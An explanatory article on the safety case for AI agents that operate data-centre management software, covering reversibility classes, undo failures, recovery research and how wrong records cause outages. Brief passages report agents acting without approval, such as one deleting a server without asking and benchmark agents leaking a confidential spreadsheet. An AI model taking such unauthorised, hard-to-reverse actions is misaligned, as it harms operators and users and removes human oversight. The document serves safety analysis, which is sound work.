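# AI agents that operate data-centre management software: hazardous and irreversible operations, and the safety case for allowing them

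## What data-centre management software does, and how an agent operates it

A data centre is a building, or part of one, that houses the computers that run websites, payment systems, company databases and AI models, along with the equipment that powers and cools them. Operators track all of this with data-centre infrastructure management (DCIM) software, which records and monitors servers, racks, power and cooling, and in many installations can also switch some equipment on and off. AI agents can now operate this software through its screens, as a person does. A wrong click may only make a database entry wrong, or it may cut power to a machine that thousands of people are using. An operator who wants to let an agent use the software therefore needs a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting.

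Few studies have looked directly at agents that operate data-centre management software. *InfraMind* (Lin, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) is the main one, and it describes an agent built for DCIM and tried on two products. Most of what researchers know about agents doing damage comes from ordinary desktop and cloud work.

### One server and what keeps it running

A company's order database might run on a single server, a flat metal box that slides into a rack. The rack is a steel cabinet about two metres tall, and it stands in a row with others in a large room called the data hall. Positions in a rack are numbered in rack units (U) of about 4.4 centimetres, so the server's location might be hall 2, rack 14, positions 20 and 21.

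The server has two power cords, each plugged into its own power distribution unit (PDU). In a rack, a PDU is typically a long strip of outlets, with one strip for side A and one for side B. Better PDUs measure the current at every outlet and let staff switch outlets on and off over the network. A separate path through the building feeds each PDU, and each path has an uninterruptible power supply (UPS), which uses batteries to carry the load when the incoming supply fails. The batteries usually last for minutes, long enough for generators to start and for a transfer switch to move the building to generator power. Engineers call this two-path supply a dual feed. If path B has the capacity to take the whole load, a technician can shut down path A for maintenance while the database keeps running on B.

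Spare equipment is usually described relative to N, the number of units that the full load requires. If a hall needs four UPS units, N+1 means five and 2N means eight, in two complete sets. In *Uptime Institute Global Data Center Survey 2026*, Donnellan, Lawrence and colleagues (2026) surveyed owners and operators for the institute, which certifies data centres. For 44% of respondents, the most common level of power redundancy was 2N, and for another 40% it was N+1. Power problems still cause outages. Of the respondents who had suffered an impactful outage in the past three years, 56% named power as the main cause of the latest one, though this figure is rough because only 85 people answered. Of those with such an outage, 89% thought that better management, processes or configuration could have avoided it.

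Nearly all the electricity a server draws becomes heat. Cooling units remove it by blowing cold air towards the fronts of the racks or, for the densest racks, by pumping liquid to the hardware. Each unit works towards a setpoint, a target temperature that staff choose. The typical rack in the Uptime survey now draws an average of 11 kilowatts, about as much as four or five electric kettles running constantly, and some racks of AI hardware draw over 100. Denser racks leave less time to correct a mistake. Roth (2026), in *Buyer Insight*, a market analysis for S&P Global, says the acceptable gap between a cooling anomaly and the response has shrunk from minutes to seconds in halls full of AI processors.

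### Records and commands

Historically, three separate software systems covered all this. According to Roth, a building management system handled facility controls, an electrical power management system monitored the power, and DCIM covered the "white space" where the IT equipment stands. The three are now converging, which is one reason it's hard to say in general what a DCIM product can do.

TechTarget's *Top data center infrastructure management software in 2026* describes these products as essentially database management systems, and lists among their functions asset and workflow management, energy and environmental monitoring, cable management, event reporting and capacity planning. The order-database server would have an entry in a tree that runs from a map to the hall, the rack and the server, and would fill two slots in a drawing of rack 14. Its connection records might show outlet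 7 on both PDU A and PDU B, along with the network ports its cables connect to. The PDUs, UPS units and cooling units have their own entries, with alarms and live readings such as current, battery charge and temperature. Sensors supply the readings, but people often have to type in the rest, so those records can be wrong or out of date.

The buttons on these screens make either record changes or control commands. A record change alters the software's information about equipment without directly acting on the equipment. If somebody deletes the server's entry from rack 14, the server keeps running in positions 20 and 21. A control command makes equipment do something, such as cutting the power when somebody clicks "off" for outlet 7. The labels don't always show which kind an operation is. Lin and colleagues list server addition and removal, power toggling and system configuration together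 as direct controls that DCIM platforms often provide, but removing a server is normally a record change because the software can't physically take a machine out of a rack.

The word "directly" in the definition matters because other systems and people act on records. One product, FNT Command, notifies every subscribed system when a record changes. How those systems respond depends on how someone configured them.

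Products differ in how much they control. According to TechTarget, FNT Command mainly documents infrastructure and its connections. EkkoSense's software measures cooling and gives staff specific instructions for adjusting it. Schneider Electric, a large maker of power equipment, splits its EcoStruxure IT range between monitoring (IT Expert) and asset management and capacity planning (IT Advisor). Nlyte, owned by the cooling company Carrier, combines its asset software with a building automation system, so that one package controls power, cooling, lighting and security. An agent with full access to FNT Command could wreck the documentation, while one with full access to Nlyte's package could, depending on the installation, turn off the cooling. "An agent that operates DCIM" is therefore too vague for a safety case, which has to specify the product and the agent's permissions.

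An administrator can also control a server's power without going through the PDU. Most servers contain a second, very small computer, the management controller, which has its own network connection and runs as long as the power cords are live, even when the server is off. Through it an administrator can remotely read temperatures, switch the server on or off, or reset it. Two common standards for communicating with the controller are IPMI and the newer Redfish. Redfish distinguishes a graceful shutdown, in which the operating system first closes its files, from a forced one, which stops the server at once. If a server has a dual feed, switching off only outlet 7 on PDU A leaves it running. Switching off both outlets cuts power to the server and its management controller, so nobody can restart the server through the controller until power returns.

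Some DCIM products connect to these controllers. Brightlayer, from the power-equipment maker Eaton, reads server data through Redfish and IPMI, according to *異質設備匯聚營運視圖 預測維護降失效風險*, an article in 網管人, a Taiwanese magazine for network administrators. An operator can grant permission to read without granting permission to reset.

### How a GUI agent works the screen

A GUI agent is an AI system that operates software through its graphical interface. It works in a loop that Lin and colleagues call perception, reasoning and action. For example, its task might be to report the load on PDU A in rack 14.

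1. The agent's program takes a screenshot of the DCIM window, which at this point shows a map of sites.
2. A recognition model finds the buttons, icons and text fields in the image and attaches a short caption to each. (Some agents skip this step and have one large vision model pick the screen coordinates directly. On a web page an agent can read the page's source code instead, but that doesn't work for desktop software.)
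3. A language model receives the task, the labelled screenshot and usually a history of earlier steps, and it outputs one action, for instance a click on the element captioned "Hall 2".
4. The program converts this into a mouse position and sends the click.
5. The program takes a new screenshot, and the loop starts again with hall 2 on the screen.

After a few more turns the agent reaches the rack, opens the PDU and reads the number. Each step depends on the one before, so if the recognition model captions an icon wrongly, the language model will make a sensible choice based on a false description. Specialist software makes such errors more likely. Lin and colleagues give the example of the sidebar in EcoStruxure IT, whose icons puzzle even human operators until they click on them. The agent may also have difficulty telling where it is, because a desktop window, unlike a web page, has no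 address to identify it, and rack 14 in hall 2 may look almost exactly like rack 14 in hall 3.

The new screenshot is also the agent's only evidence of what its click did. For a record change this is decent evidence, because the screen displays the database that was changed. For a control command it is weaker, because the screen shows a sensor reading, and Roth notes that some DCIM platforms collect readings only at intervals of five minutes or more. An agent that switches off an outlet and takes a screenshot ten seconds later may see the old reading, conclude that the click failed, and click again. If the button toggles between on and off, the second click turns the outlet back on. Nobody has reported this happening with an agent in a data centre, but the risk follows from how the agent's loop and the sensor polling work. Human operators face the same problem, but they know that the display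 lags.

### Scripts, programming interfaces and the case for the screen

Robotic process automation (RPA), which predates GUI agents, replays a sequence of clicks and keystrokes that a person wrote in advance. An RPA script does the same thing every time, so it is easy to test, but it breaks when a vendor moves a button. Lin and colleagues' main criticism of RPA is the work needed to maintain it. A GUI agent chooses each action based on what is on the screen, so it can handle a moved button or an unexpected dialog box, but nobody can list in advance which clicks it will make.

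A programming interface, or API, lets a program operate the software without using a screen. The program sends a structured message that names an operation and an object, such as outlet 7 on a particular PDU, and receives a structured reply, so there are no icons to misread. Many engineers would expect an agent to work this way. *Agentic AI shows promise* (O'Brien, 2025), an Uptime Institute briefing, describes data-centre agents as acting through API calls, but treats many of their benefits as still theoretical. The main safety argument for an API is that it makes it easier for the operator to restrict what an agent may request.

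One reason for an agent to use the screen is the variety of equipment. Eaton's technology manager told 網管人 that the UPS units, PDUs and cooling equipment in a company's machine room often come from different brands, each with its own management interface, so engineers may need several windows open at once just to check their status. A GUI agent can in principle use all of those windows without anyone building a connection to each product.

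Missing or awkward APIs are another reason for an agent to work through the screen. The leading products do have APIs, which TechTarget's descriptions mention repeatedly, but using them takes work. Nlyte (2026), in a brochure for a coding assistant, concedes that teams often spend more time researching its API than building with it, and that developers who don't clearly understand the data risk misconfiguring their integrations. Nlyte has a reason to stress these problems because it sells the assistant as a solution, but vendors seldom exaggerate the faults of their own interfaces. O'Brien also describes integrating a language model into a structured API as highly complex. The argument for using the screen is strongest for older equipment with no usable API, and fairly weak for a new installation of a major product.

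Staff shortages give operators a commercial reason to use agents. Donnellan and colleagues found that 53% of operators had difficulty finding qualified candidates in 2026, up from 46% a year earlier. Electrical staff and junior-to-mid-level operations staff were the scarcest. An agent that can find its way around unfamiliar software is attractive to a site that can't hire someone who already knows it, though it is less clear that the agent makes up for the missing judgement. The shortage also leaves fewer people to notice the agent's mistakes.

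### What the vendors' AI features do in 2026

DCIM vendors now advertise AI heavily. They use the term for answering questions, recommending actions and executing them, which a safety case must treat separately.

Most of the new features answer questions or recommend actions. Nlyte (2026), in the brochure for its Nlyte Intelligence product, describes a sequence of question, insight and action, in which the software handles the first two and staff take the action. For example, a facilities engineer might ask which equipment would be at risk during a planned cooling switch-over. The software answers from live data, and the engineer decides whether to go ahead. Nlyte's newsletter lists this product in a suite of four, with asset placement, visibility for remote sites, and a "copilot" for automation. Nlyte's *Brochure and Cut Sheets* describes the copilot as a tool that explains the API to developers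 and gives them code examples, not as an agent that operates equipment.

Equipment placement is a borderline case between advice and action. TechTarget reports that Nlyte's software automatically allocates space for up to 100 servers and chassis in one project. The allocation is a plan in the software's records, and people still have to move the machines into place.

TechTarget lists automated anomaly detection, battery-life forecasts and load-balancing recommendations among the AI functions that Schneider Electric is building into EcoStruxure IT. Schneider Electric's *EcoStruxure™ IT solutions deliver on vision*, from February 2026, includes anomaly detection in the plans for that year, along with "data agents", an alarm analyser and a chatbot. The company also offers a service outside its DCIM product. In *From insight to action*, Nelson (2026), a Schneider technology chief, describes a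 main agent that directs smaller ones, including one that filters alarms and recommends responses. Technicians validate the recommendations and handle any physical intervention in the plant.

Eaton's Brightlayer can issue control commands, but it follows fixed rules, with triggers and responses that a person chose in advance. When the remaining UPS battery time approaches a threshold, the software helps to shut down virtual machines and servers safely, and when a cooling unit fails, it can start a standby unit. Eaton's manager told 網管人 that people should still approve major changes and anything involving the release of fire suppression. Some products that sit on top of DCIM and building systems do use AI to calculate and make equipment adjustments. Roth names EkkoSense, Lucend and Phaidra AI as vendors of such analytics and control layers, which the vendors claim cut cooling energy by 25–40%.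 Optimising a cooling plant within limits is a much narrower job than operating a general management console.

Operators' preferences follow the same gradient. Donnellan and colleagues asked which decisions respondents would leave to an adequately trained AI, and 71% accepted analysis of sensor data and alarms, 31% accepted control of settings such as cooling setpoints within fixed ranges, and 16% accepted automated configuration changes to mechanical and electrical equipment. The question didn't specify a type of AI, so the 16% doesn't measure acceptance of GUI agents in particular.

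## When an operation can be undone

A wrong change to a data centre's records or equipment matters less if somebody can undo it. Whether anybody can depends on the installation as much as on the operation, so it makes little sense to call an operation reversible in itself. Suppose an agent deletes the order-database server's entry from rack 14. In one installation, the DCIM software keeps every earlier version of the entry, and the agent's account is allowed to restore one. In another, the only copy is in last night's backup, and an administrator has to load it. In a third, nobody kept a copy.

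*POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) repeats the classical definition from research on automated planning, in which an action is reversible if some sequence of further actions restores the state before it. The definition doesn't specify who must be able to take those further actions. *GoEx* (Patil, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), which describes a design for software that executes AI-generated actions, points out that somebody with full administrator rights can undo changes to files or databases, while an ordinary user of an email service may have no such option. One remedy it suggests is for the software to save its own copy of an email before deleting it, so that the deletion can be reversed.

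Waghmare and Sufi (2026) show in *Can You Undo It?* that whether closing a browser tab can be undone depends on the setting. They entered drafts in a web form, closed the tab and reopened it with the browser's restore command. Unsaved text in a plain text box came back in the versions of Chromium and Firefox they tested, but not in Safari. Text in a rich-text editor came back in none of them. The test setups differed in more than the browser, so the Safari result may not be due to Safari itself. An agent halfway through a long form in browser-based management software would face the same uncertainty about recovering its entries.

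### Three conditions and five classes

Waghmare and Sufi, who work at Two Much Labs in Singapore, set three conditions for restoring an earlier state exactly:

1. A version history, or a copy made before the operation, holds the earlier state in full.
2. The actor can already write that state back without another person's help.
3. No outside party has seen, received or acted on the changed state.

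An audit log that lists every change may meet only the first of the three conditions. An agent that has to ask an administrator to load a backup does not meet the second.

The third condition is awkward for DCIM. For example, FNT Command might notify a ticketing system of a change, and the ticketing system might send a technician to rack 14 before the agent restores the entry. Waghmare and Sufi classify deliberately sending information to outsiders as irreversible, but under their convention a notification that merely accompanies a change doesn't affect how the change is classified. They concede that the boundary between these cases needs clearer guidance. The convention looks too lenient for a data centre, because the system that receives the notification may act on it.

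From these conditions they build five classes, each with a suggested rule for how freely an agent may act.

| Class | When it applies | Suggested rule |
|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | The operation changes nothing outside the agent | Act |
| R1, restorable | All three conditions hold | Act, then notify |
| R2, compensable | A known further action reaches an equivalent state that the responsible person accepts, at a limited and knowable cost | Ask, or act within a pre-approved budget |
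| R3, hard to recover | Recovery needs a person, an outside process or open-ended effort; also covers changes to access, credentials, availability or physical state | Ask every time |
| R4, irreversible | The operation discloses information, destroys something for good, or has another consequence that nobody can recall or compensate | Never act autonomously |

A person may still authorise an R4 operation. The class only stops the agent from performing it on its own initiative.

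Restoration (R1) returns the exact earlier state, while compensation (R2) repairs the effect but leaves an accepted difference. If an agent deletes the server's entry and then types in an identical one, the drawing of rack 14 looks right again, but the new entry may have a different internal number and an empty change history. An operator may well accept these differences, but someone has to decide which ones are tolerable and specify them.

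Compensation is an old idea from databases. *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026) traces it to "sagas", which split a long transaction into short ones and pair each with an operation that undoes its side effects. Several research systems now do this for AI agents. According to Kang and colleagues, STRATUS keeps a stack of executed actions and has a dedicated "undo agent" to reverse them. SagaLLM relies on a language model to find the compensating operation, but *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* objects that the model may hallucinate it.

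Waghmare and Sufi's classifier assigns a class without using an AI model. It looks up the tool in a registry, checks the details of the request against fixed rules, and assigns the class of the worst effect. It treats anything it doesn't recognise as R4. An operator can lower an operation to R1 by arranging for a backup beforehand, but the original class applies again if the backup can't be made. The operator has to supply the backup because the classifier only checks for confirmation that one exists.

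This scheme fits a GUI agent imperfectly. It needs a named operation with its details, such as "delete entry, rack 14, position 20", but a GUI agent issues a click at a point on the screen, so something else would have to work out what the click will do. The classes also apply only if the operation happens as requested. If an agent means to open an entry, which is R0, but clicks the delete icon next to it, the R0 class does not show whether the deletion can be undone.

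### A restored copy can erase later work

Suppose the server's entry gives its position as 20 and its outlet on PDU A as 7. At 10:00 the agent saves a copy of the whole entry, then changes the position to 22 by mistake. At 10:20 a colleague notices that the power cord is actually in outlet 9 and corrects that field. At 11:00 the agent discovers its error and restores the saved copy. This correctly returns the position to 20, but it also overwrites the colleague's correction and sets the outlet back to 7.

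The entry now matches its state before the agent changed it, so a check comparing the two would report a perfect recovery. The colleague has no reason to look again. Somebody who later relies on the record to switch off the server could instead switch off whatever is plugged into outlet 7.

Waghmare and Sufi tested the same situation with text files, using four versions of a file, three recovery methods and four scenarios, for 48 results. When nobody had edited the file after the agent, every method restored it. When somebody had since edited a different paragraph, restoring the whole saved copy erased that edit in all four versions. A more cautious method, which restores the copy only if the file hasn't changed since the agent's edit, stopped and kept the later edit. The best method was a three-way merge, which compares the saved copy, the agent's version and the current version, and removes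 only the agent's change. When the two edits touched the same line, the merge also stopped and left the problem for a person, while the whole-copy method again erased the later edit. In the fourth scenario no copy was available, and the software withheld the agent's edit.

For the server's entry, the equivalent of a merge is to restore only the position field. That works if the position and outlet fields are independent. If the colleague had chosen a new outlet because the agent's wrong position made it look closer, restoring the position would leave a correction that no longer made sense, and comparing the fields would not reveal the problem.

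The tests on Git, which keeps the history of a set of files, and SQLite, a small database program, found more ways that undoing can go wrong. Waghmare and Sufi ran six tools through 16 scenarios, each with two sample texts. Undoing an ordinary Git commit (a saved set of changes) worked. When they did the same during an unfinished merge, the files came back but Git lost its record that a merge was under way. Worse, after a colleague had added a later commit, the instruction to go back one commit removed the colleague's commit and kept the agent's. Any "undo last change" button in shared software can cause the same mistake if it undoes the latest change regardless of who made it.

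In a SQLite test, the agent's tool created a table and somebody else added a row to it. Undoing the agent's action by deleting the table returned the database to exactly its starting state, but also deleted the other person's row. A more selective method saved the old values and reversed an update only where the row still held the agent's value. It preserved later changes to other rows and did nothing when somebody had changed the same row. In all these tests, the edits came one after another. The case where a person saves a change during the rollback is still untested.

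### How far to trust the labels

The registry behind the classifier covers 536 tools from 20 servers that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting AI models to software. Waghmare and Sufi labelled 333 of the tools R0. Of the 203 that change something, they put more than half (115) in R4. The labels are drafts written with AI assistance.

To check the registry's classes, Sufi reviewed 150 tools, mostly by approving ratings that an AI had proposed, and gave a class to 148. Of these, 75 matched the registry, 67 were rated higher, meaning harder to undo, and six were rated lower. The disagreement was worst for R1, the class of tools that an agent may use to make changes without asking. The review confirmed that label for one of the 31 tools that had it.

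A coauthor's AI-assisted review can't establish which set of ratings is right, and the paper doesn't claim that it does. But many of the differences between the sets came from assumptions about who might observe a change and who could carry out the recovery, so a data-centre operator who used the labels would also be adopting those assumptions.

MCP's own labels are no substitute for the registry. Tools can carry hints such as "read-only" or "destructive", but converting these hints into classes produced a different class from the registry's for 118 of 481 comparable tools. The hints also cannot express compensation.

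Waghmare and Sufi also worked out where an approval gate based on their classes would have paused an agent in 2,158 recorded runs of Claude 3.7 Sonnet from two existing benchmarks. In 29 runs, they could link a successful attack on the agent to a particular action. The gate would have paused at all 29 of those actions, compared with 18 for a simpler rule that separates reading from writing. The whole gain came from treating web retrieval as a possible route for leaks rather than as ordinary reading.

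Sorting operations by reversibility also would not have reduced the number of interruptions in this study. Across 1,209 harmless runs, the gate would have required approval 1,904 times, nine more than the simpler rule.

None of the tests involved DCIM software, PDUs or cooling equipment. The counterexamples apply to these systems better than the percentages do, because one failed undo is enough to refute the claim that undo always works. The evidence is strong enough to support Waghmare and Sufi's conclusion that having an undo command doesn't justify letting an agent act alone.

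### Severity and time

Whether an operation can be undone is a poor guide to how much harm it does. Suppose a company's order database loses power for two minutes. Staff restore the supply, the database repairs itself from its logs, and the company compensates the customers whose orders failed. Everyone involved may accept the outcome. If the same server had been routing emergency calls, someone could have died during those two minutes, even though the technical recovery would have been identical. Conversely, an agent that overwrites a trivial note without keeping a copy has done something irreversible but harmless.

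Waghmare and Sufi make this distinction themselves, but their R3 class includes every change to availability or physical state, however easily staff could reverse it. They list this as a limitation. For a data centre, the broad class is the safer choice, since the agent would have to ask before switching any outlet.

Recovery also has a deadline. Patil and colleagues give the example of an email, which the sender can't recall once some time has passed. Backups expire too. Suppose an operator keeps them for 30 days, and on 1 March an agent overwrites the record of a server's position and maintenance history. Nobody opens the entry until 20 April, when a technician comes to remove the machine. The last good backup expired about three weeks earlier. The technician can still find the server's position by looking in the hall, but can't recover the maintenance history by inspecting the machine,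 so that loss became permanent when the backup expired. Waghmare and Sufi's registry has a field for such deadlines, but they didn't test what happens when one passes.

How long a backup must be kept therefore depends on how long errors stay hidden. In *CUA-Recovery*, Hu, Li and colleagues (2026) traced 619 failed runs by six agents doing ordinary desktop work. Of the errors they annotated, 78.1% came to light three or more steps after the agent made them, with a median delay of 17 steps. Most were mistakes such as choosing records from the wrong year, or misreading a quantity and then ordering by it, rather than stray clicks. Seventeen steps may take only minutes, but these agents were still working with the faulty data. An error in an asset record can stay hidden for months if nobody reads the record.

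### Agents that repair their own damage

An agent might be able to recover from a mistake itself if it notices that something is wrong. Hu and colleagues collected 2,250 faulty states from runs of 100 tasks and had agents take over up to 25 steps after the mistake. They gave the agents the earlier history but did not tell them that anything had gone wrong. The highest rate of noticing the error was 44.0%, and the highest rate of finishing the task in at least one of three attempts was 25.5%. Success at ordinary tasks was a poor guide to whether an agent would notice errors. Kimi-K3 completed 66.9% of the tasks in a standard desktop benchmark from a clean start, but noticed at most 18.5% of the errors in its own failed runs. Training on examples of recovery raised one smaller model's average rate of noticing errors from 19.9% to 35.2%.

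In *Lost in Recovery*, Bang, Park and colleagues (2026) put agents into faulty states on Linux and Windows desktops and found that they rarely returned to an earlier state unprompted. Making recovery explicit, with the earlier state as the target, raised the success rate more than tenfold. This suggests that agents have at least some ability to recover, but a safety case shouldn't assume that they will use it.

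To check whether a return was successful, Bang and colleagues repeat the remaining steps of a run that had succeeded before and see whether it succeeds again. A matching screenshot isn't enough, because a hidden configuration file may have changed while the screen looks identical. Repeating the steps is a good test on a virtual desktop, but in a live data centre it could send the commands to real equipment a second time.

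Once somebody has detected the harm, there are usually several ways to repair it. In *Human-Guided Harm Recovery for Computer Use Agents*, Li, CH-Wang and colleagues (2026) collected 1,130 human comparisons of recovery plans. People tended to prefer fast, narrowly targeted plans, even when they were less thorough. They also disagreed a great deal. On the 130 pairs that two people rated, the agreement score was 0.15, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

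Li and colleagues trained a small model on these preferences and had it choose among ten plans that the agent proposed. They tested this on BackBench, a set of 50 tasks in which an agent has already caused harm, for instance by posting a confidential spreadsheet in a public channel. Human judges preferred the repairs chosen this way to the unaided agent's about 67% of the time, but a preferred repair may still be incomplete. Li and colleagues also assume that something else has detected the harm, which Hu and colleagues' results suggest is the harder part, and they acknowledge that some harms are irreversible. The preference for fast repairs may not suit a data centre, where an engineer might want to know why a circuit lost power before restoring it.

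Another approach returns the agent to a saved state, so it doesn't have to devise a repair. *AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) saves a checkpoint at each of the agent's decisions, containing the agent's working memory and the files in its workspace. When the agent is stuck, it picks a checkpoint, writes itself a note about what went wrong, and starts again from there. On 82 engineering tasks, rewinding raised GPT-5.4's success rate from 62.2% to 87.8%. In a harder test, Zhuang and colleagues continued 50 runs that had already failed repeatedly, each both with and without rewinding. The agent rescued 30% of them with rewinding and 8% without it.

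One case shows both compensation and restoration. An agent ran a program with the wrong setting and overwrote six deliberately faulty test files that it was supposed to preserve. Without a rewind, it later compensated by making new faulty files that behaved like the old ones, but the contents didn't match and the task failed. Rewinding to just before the mistake restored the originals and kept the agent's earlier good work.

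### What a checkpoint leaves out

AgentRewind restores the files in one directory tree. It does not undo network requests, calls to outside services or changes to the state of other running programs. Virtual-machine snapshots, which Lin and colleagues used while their agent explored DCIM software, have a similar limit. *Revisable by Design* (2026) makes the general point that software can always roll back what the agent knows but can only partly roll back the world, to an extent that depends on the action.

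If an agent sends a command over the network to switch off a PDU outlet and then restores a checkpoint from before the command, its memory and files revert but the outlet stays off. If the checkpoint includes the DCIM database, the screen may show the outlet as on until the next sensor reading arrives.

Restoring an agent's memory without also undoing its actions can be worse than not rewinding at all. When Zhuang and colleagues restored the agent's memory but deliberately left its files unchanged, success fell to 43.9%, compared with 62.2% for an agent that couldn't rewind. Real equipment would always create this mismatch, because rewinding the agent's memory doesn't restore the equipment to its earlier state.

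An agent may also repeat operations after a restore. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of 435 works, warns that a restored agent tends to phrase its requests slightly differently, so an outside service treats them as new and may, for example, make a payment twice. Only 27 of the works offered any way to roll back. AgentRewind avoids part of the problem by reading the steps before the checkpoint from a log instead of executing them again, but this doesn't cancel commands the agent sent after the checkpoint.

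An agent may not know what there is to undo. *Evidence-Guided Recovery for AI Agents with Ambiguous Tool Outcomes and Partial Execution* (2026) notes that an error message from a remote service doesn't prove that the request had no effect. For example, a PDU could switch off an outlet and lose the connection before confirming it. The agent would see a failure, and if it then retried or tried to undo the operation, it would be guessing whether the outlet was off.

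Other proposals deal with this before the agent acts. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) sorts actions by whether the system can compensate for them, and requires explicit authorisation for those where it can't. It adds that when several agents work at once, reversing one agent's actions may require coordination with the others. This is the same problem as the colleague's lost correction, except that agents act faster.

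*Agent libOS* (2026) argues that a local log can't secure outside effects on its own, and lists mechanisms that can help, including operations that are safe to repeat. A command that sets an outlet to "off" is safe to repeat, but retrying a toggle after a lost confirmation may turn the power back on while somebody is working on the equipment.

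## Deleting servers and changing rack records

An agent told to "delete the server" could do any of four things: remove the server's record from the DCIM software, start a decommissioning job, delete a virtual machine, or power off a physical server and erase its disks. If the server runs a company's order database, removing the record leaves the database running, while erasing the disks could lose every order the company has taken. A colleague would usually know from the context which operation the speaker meant, and could ask if unsure, but an agent may simply choose a button because its label matches the instruction.

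### What "delete" can mean

Deleting a server's record removes the information the software holds about it, but the people who use the server notice nothing. At the University of Iowa, which uses the open-source product openDCIM, the data-centre team records each device's location, serial number, network addresses, owner and administrators, along with notes on repairs and replaced parts. If somebody deletes a record, a technician can read the serial number off the machine again, but the repair notes may exist nowhere else. If the software also uses the record to monitor the server, the server's alarms may stop too.

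A decommissioning job is a series of steps for retiring a server, such as getting the owner's approval, copying the data, shutting the machine down and disposing of its disks. i-doit, which makes IT documentation software, sells an add-on that runs the disposal as a workflow, with logs, notifications and permissions for each step. In IBM's asset-management software, a user marks an item as decommissioned by changing its status. An agent that marks a server as decommissioned by mistake causes little immediate harm, and somebody can cancel the job in its early stages. But the technicians who carry out the later steps will reasonably assume that somebody decided to retire the server, and cancelling the job can't restore disks they have already destroyed.

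A virtual machine is a simulated computer, and one physical server can run dozens of them. Deleting a virtual machine immediately stops the service it provides and normally removes its disk files. Some software also has a command that takes the machine off the list but keeps its files, so an administrator can add it back. Snapshots rarely help after a deletion because the software usually stores them with the machine and deletes them too, so recovery requires a backup kept somewhere else. Users of a busy machine notice within seconds that it is gone, but if a machine only runs the year-end accounts, nobody may miss it until the backup has expired.

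Staff can reverse a physical server's power-off by switching the machine on again, though they lose any unsaved work. If they erase its disks, they can recover the data only from a copy held elsewhere. Overwriting the disks destroys their contents, and if the disks are encrypted, deleting the key has the same effect within seconds. Installing a new operating system can also overwrite the old data, and some management products can do this installation. EasyDCIM's *Devices & Assets Management*, for instance, covers operating-system installation alongside asset tracking and control of power ports in a single product.

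A safeguard that checks only for the word "delete" may miss the most dangerous command. DaoCloud's *Manage Devices*, documentation from a Chinese cloud-software company, describes one menu that holds power-off, forced reboot, installation over the network and "Delete". The forced reboot comes with a warning about unsaved data. "Delete" removes the device from the platform, but the installation command would normally write a new system to the disk.

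### How products treat a deleted record

"Delete" can have two meanings even within one product. In Device42, a commercial DCIM product, deleting a device on the rack edit page only clears its place in the rack and keeps its record, according to Device42's *If I need to remove a device from the rack*. An agent that learned from this page that "delete" is fairly harmless could make a serious mistake by using it elsewhere in the software.

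Some products keep a deleted device's data. Schneider Electric's *Deleting a device* describes such a "soft delete" in Power Monitoring Expert, the company's software for monitoring electrical equipment. After the user confirms the deletion, the software marks the device as "Historical" and hides it from the default view, but keeps all its past data for analysis. Users can bring the device back into view by changing a filter, although seeing its old data isn't the same as monitoring it again. EcoStruxure IT is a separate product, so an operator can't assume that its delete button works the same way.

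openDCIM maps each power connection from the device to the power strip, the panel and the source feed, according to SourceForge, a directory of open-source software. When a server's entry disappears, the connection has nothing at one end, and the software must either delete it too or leave it incomplete. LinuxLinks' *openDCIM* lists a full audit log of every transaction among the product's features, and Polok (2022), in *Managing CERN Data Centres with OpenDCIM*, shows an action log in the modified version that the physics laboratory CERN runs. An administrator might use such a log to retype a lost entry, but that is compensation, not restoration. The safest way for an operator to find out what deletion removes is to create a dummy server in a test copy of the software, delete it, and see what has happened to its connections, alarms and history.

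Confirmation dialogs vary too. *Remove a power delivery device*, from the server maker Hewlett Packard Enterprise (HPE), tells users to review the confirmation message "if any" before clicking "Yes, remove". Even when a message appears, a question like "Are you sure?" doesn't help an agent that has confidently chosen the wrong device. In Lin and colleagues' demonstration, their agent asked a person before deleting a server, whereas another agent proceeded without asking.

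Logs and backups only help if they aren't deleted or lost. Device42's *Release Summary v5.9.0* lists a new function for deleting older audit logs and trend data, which an agent's account should not have permission to use. *dcTrack 9.0.0 Release Notes*, for another commercial DCIM product, recommends sending the daily backups to remote storage. Even with a remote copy, restoring a whole backup to recover one server's entry would erase every change people have made since that backup.

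### How a wrong position leads to the wrong plug

An error in the rack drawing does not affect equipment until somebody acts on it. Suppose the order-database server is in positions 20 and 21 of rack 14, and a retired test server of the same model is directly above it, in positions 22 and 23. The error could then affect the equipment as follows.

1. An agent that is tidying up the drawing swaps the two entries by mistake. Each server still has a place and the two don't overlap, so the software gives no warning.
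2. Both machines keep running for three weeks, and nobody has a reason to compare the drawing with the rack.
3. A manager approves the removal of the test server. The work order gives its location as rack 14, positions 20 and 21.
4. A technician finds a server of the right model there and pulls out both power cords, so the dual feed offers no protection.
5. The order database stops. Staff look it up in the software, which sends them to positions 22 and 23, where they find a server running normally. The wrong record has now also slowed down the repair.

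The technician has several chances to catch the mistake. The serial number on the machine won't match the one on the work order. The power cords may lead to different outlets from those recorded for the test server, because the agent swapped the recorded positions but not the recorded connections. Many servers also have a light that staff can switch on remotely to identify the machine. A hurried technician who has a precise location may skip these checks.

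Labels can make the error harder to catch. SourceForge lists a work-order builder in openDCIM that exports data for printing cable labels. If somebody prints new labels after the swap, any wrong position on them will match the wrong drawing. The technician would then seem to have two sources of evidence, although both came from the same mistake.

Wrong positions also arise without any agent. Polok reported that CERN staff had disabled the function for moving devices in the rack view because it was buggy, and that they planned a visual report of position errors. CERN's installation had about 12,000 servers in 1,200 racks, with some 30,000 power connections, so nobody could be expected to remember where everything was. HPE's *Remove a rack from management* explains that the management appliance can place equipment from one rack into two, because it treats enclosures without linking cables as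 being in separate racks, and somebody then has to correct the records.

The University of Iowa allows only a few members of its data-centre team to edit openDCIM, and the person who requested a change receives a report, screenshot or email confirming it. This should reduce careless edits, but a screenshot only proves that somebody changed the record, not that the record matches the rack. An agent that checks its own work on the screen can't tell whether they match either.

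### Power capacity that only looks free

Deleting the record of a server that is still installed can cause harm by making its rack appear to have more spare capacity than it does. Planners use DCIM to find racks with enough space, power and cooling for new equipment, and the software doesn't count what a server uses once its record is gone.

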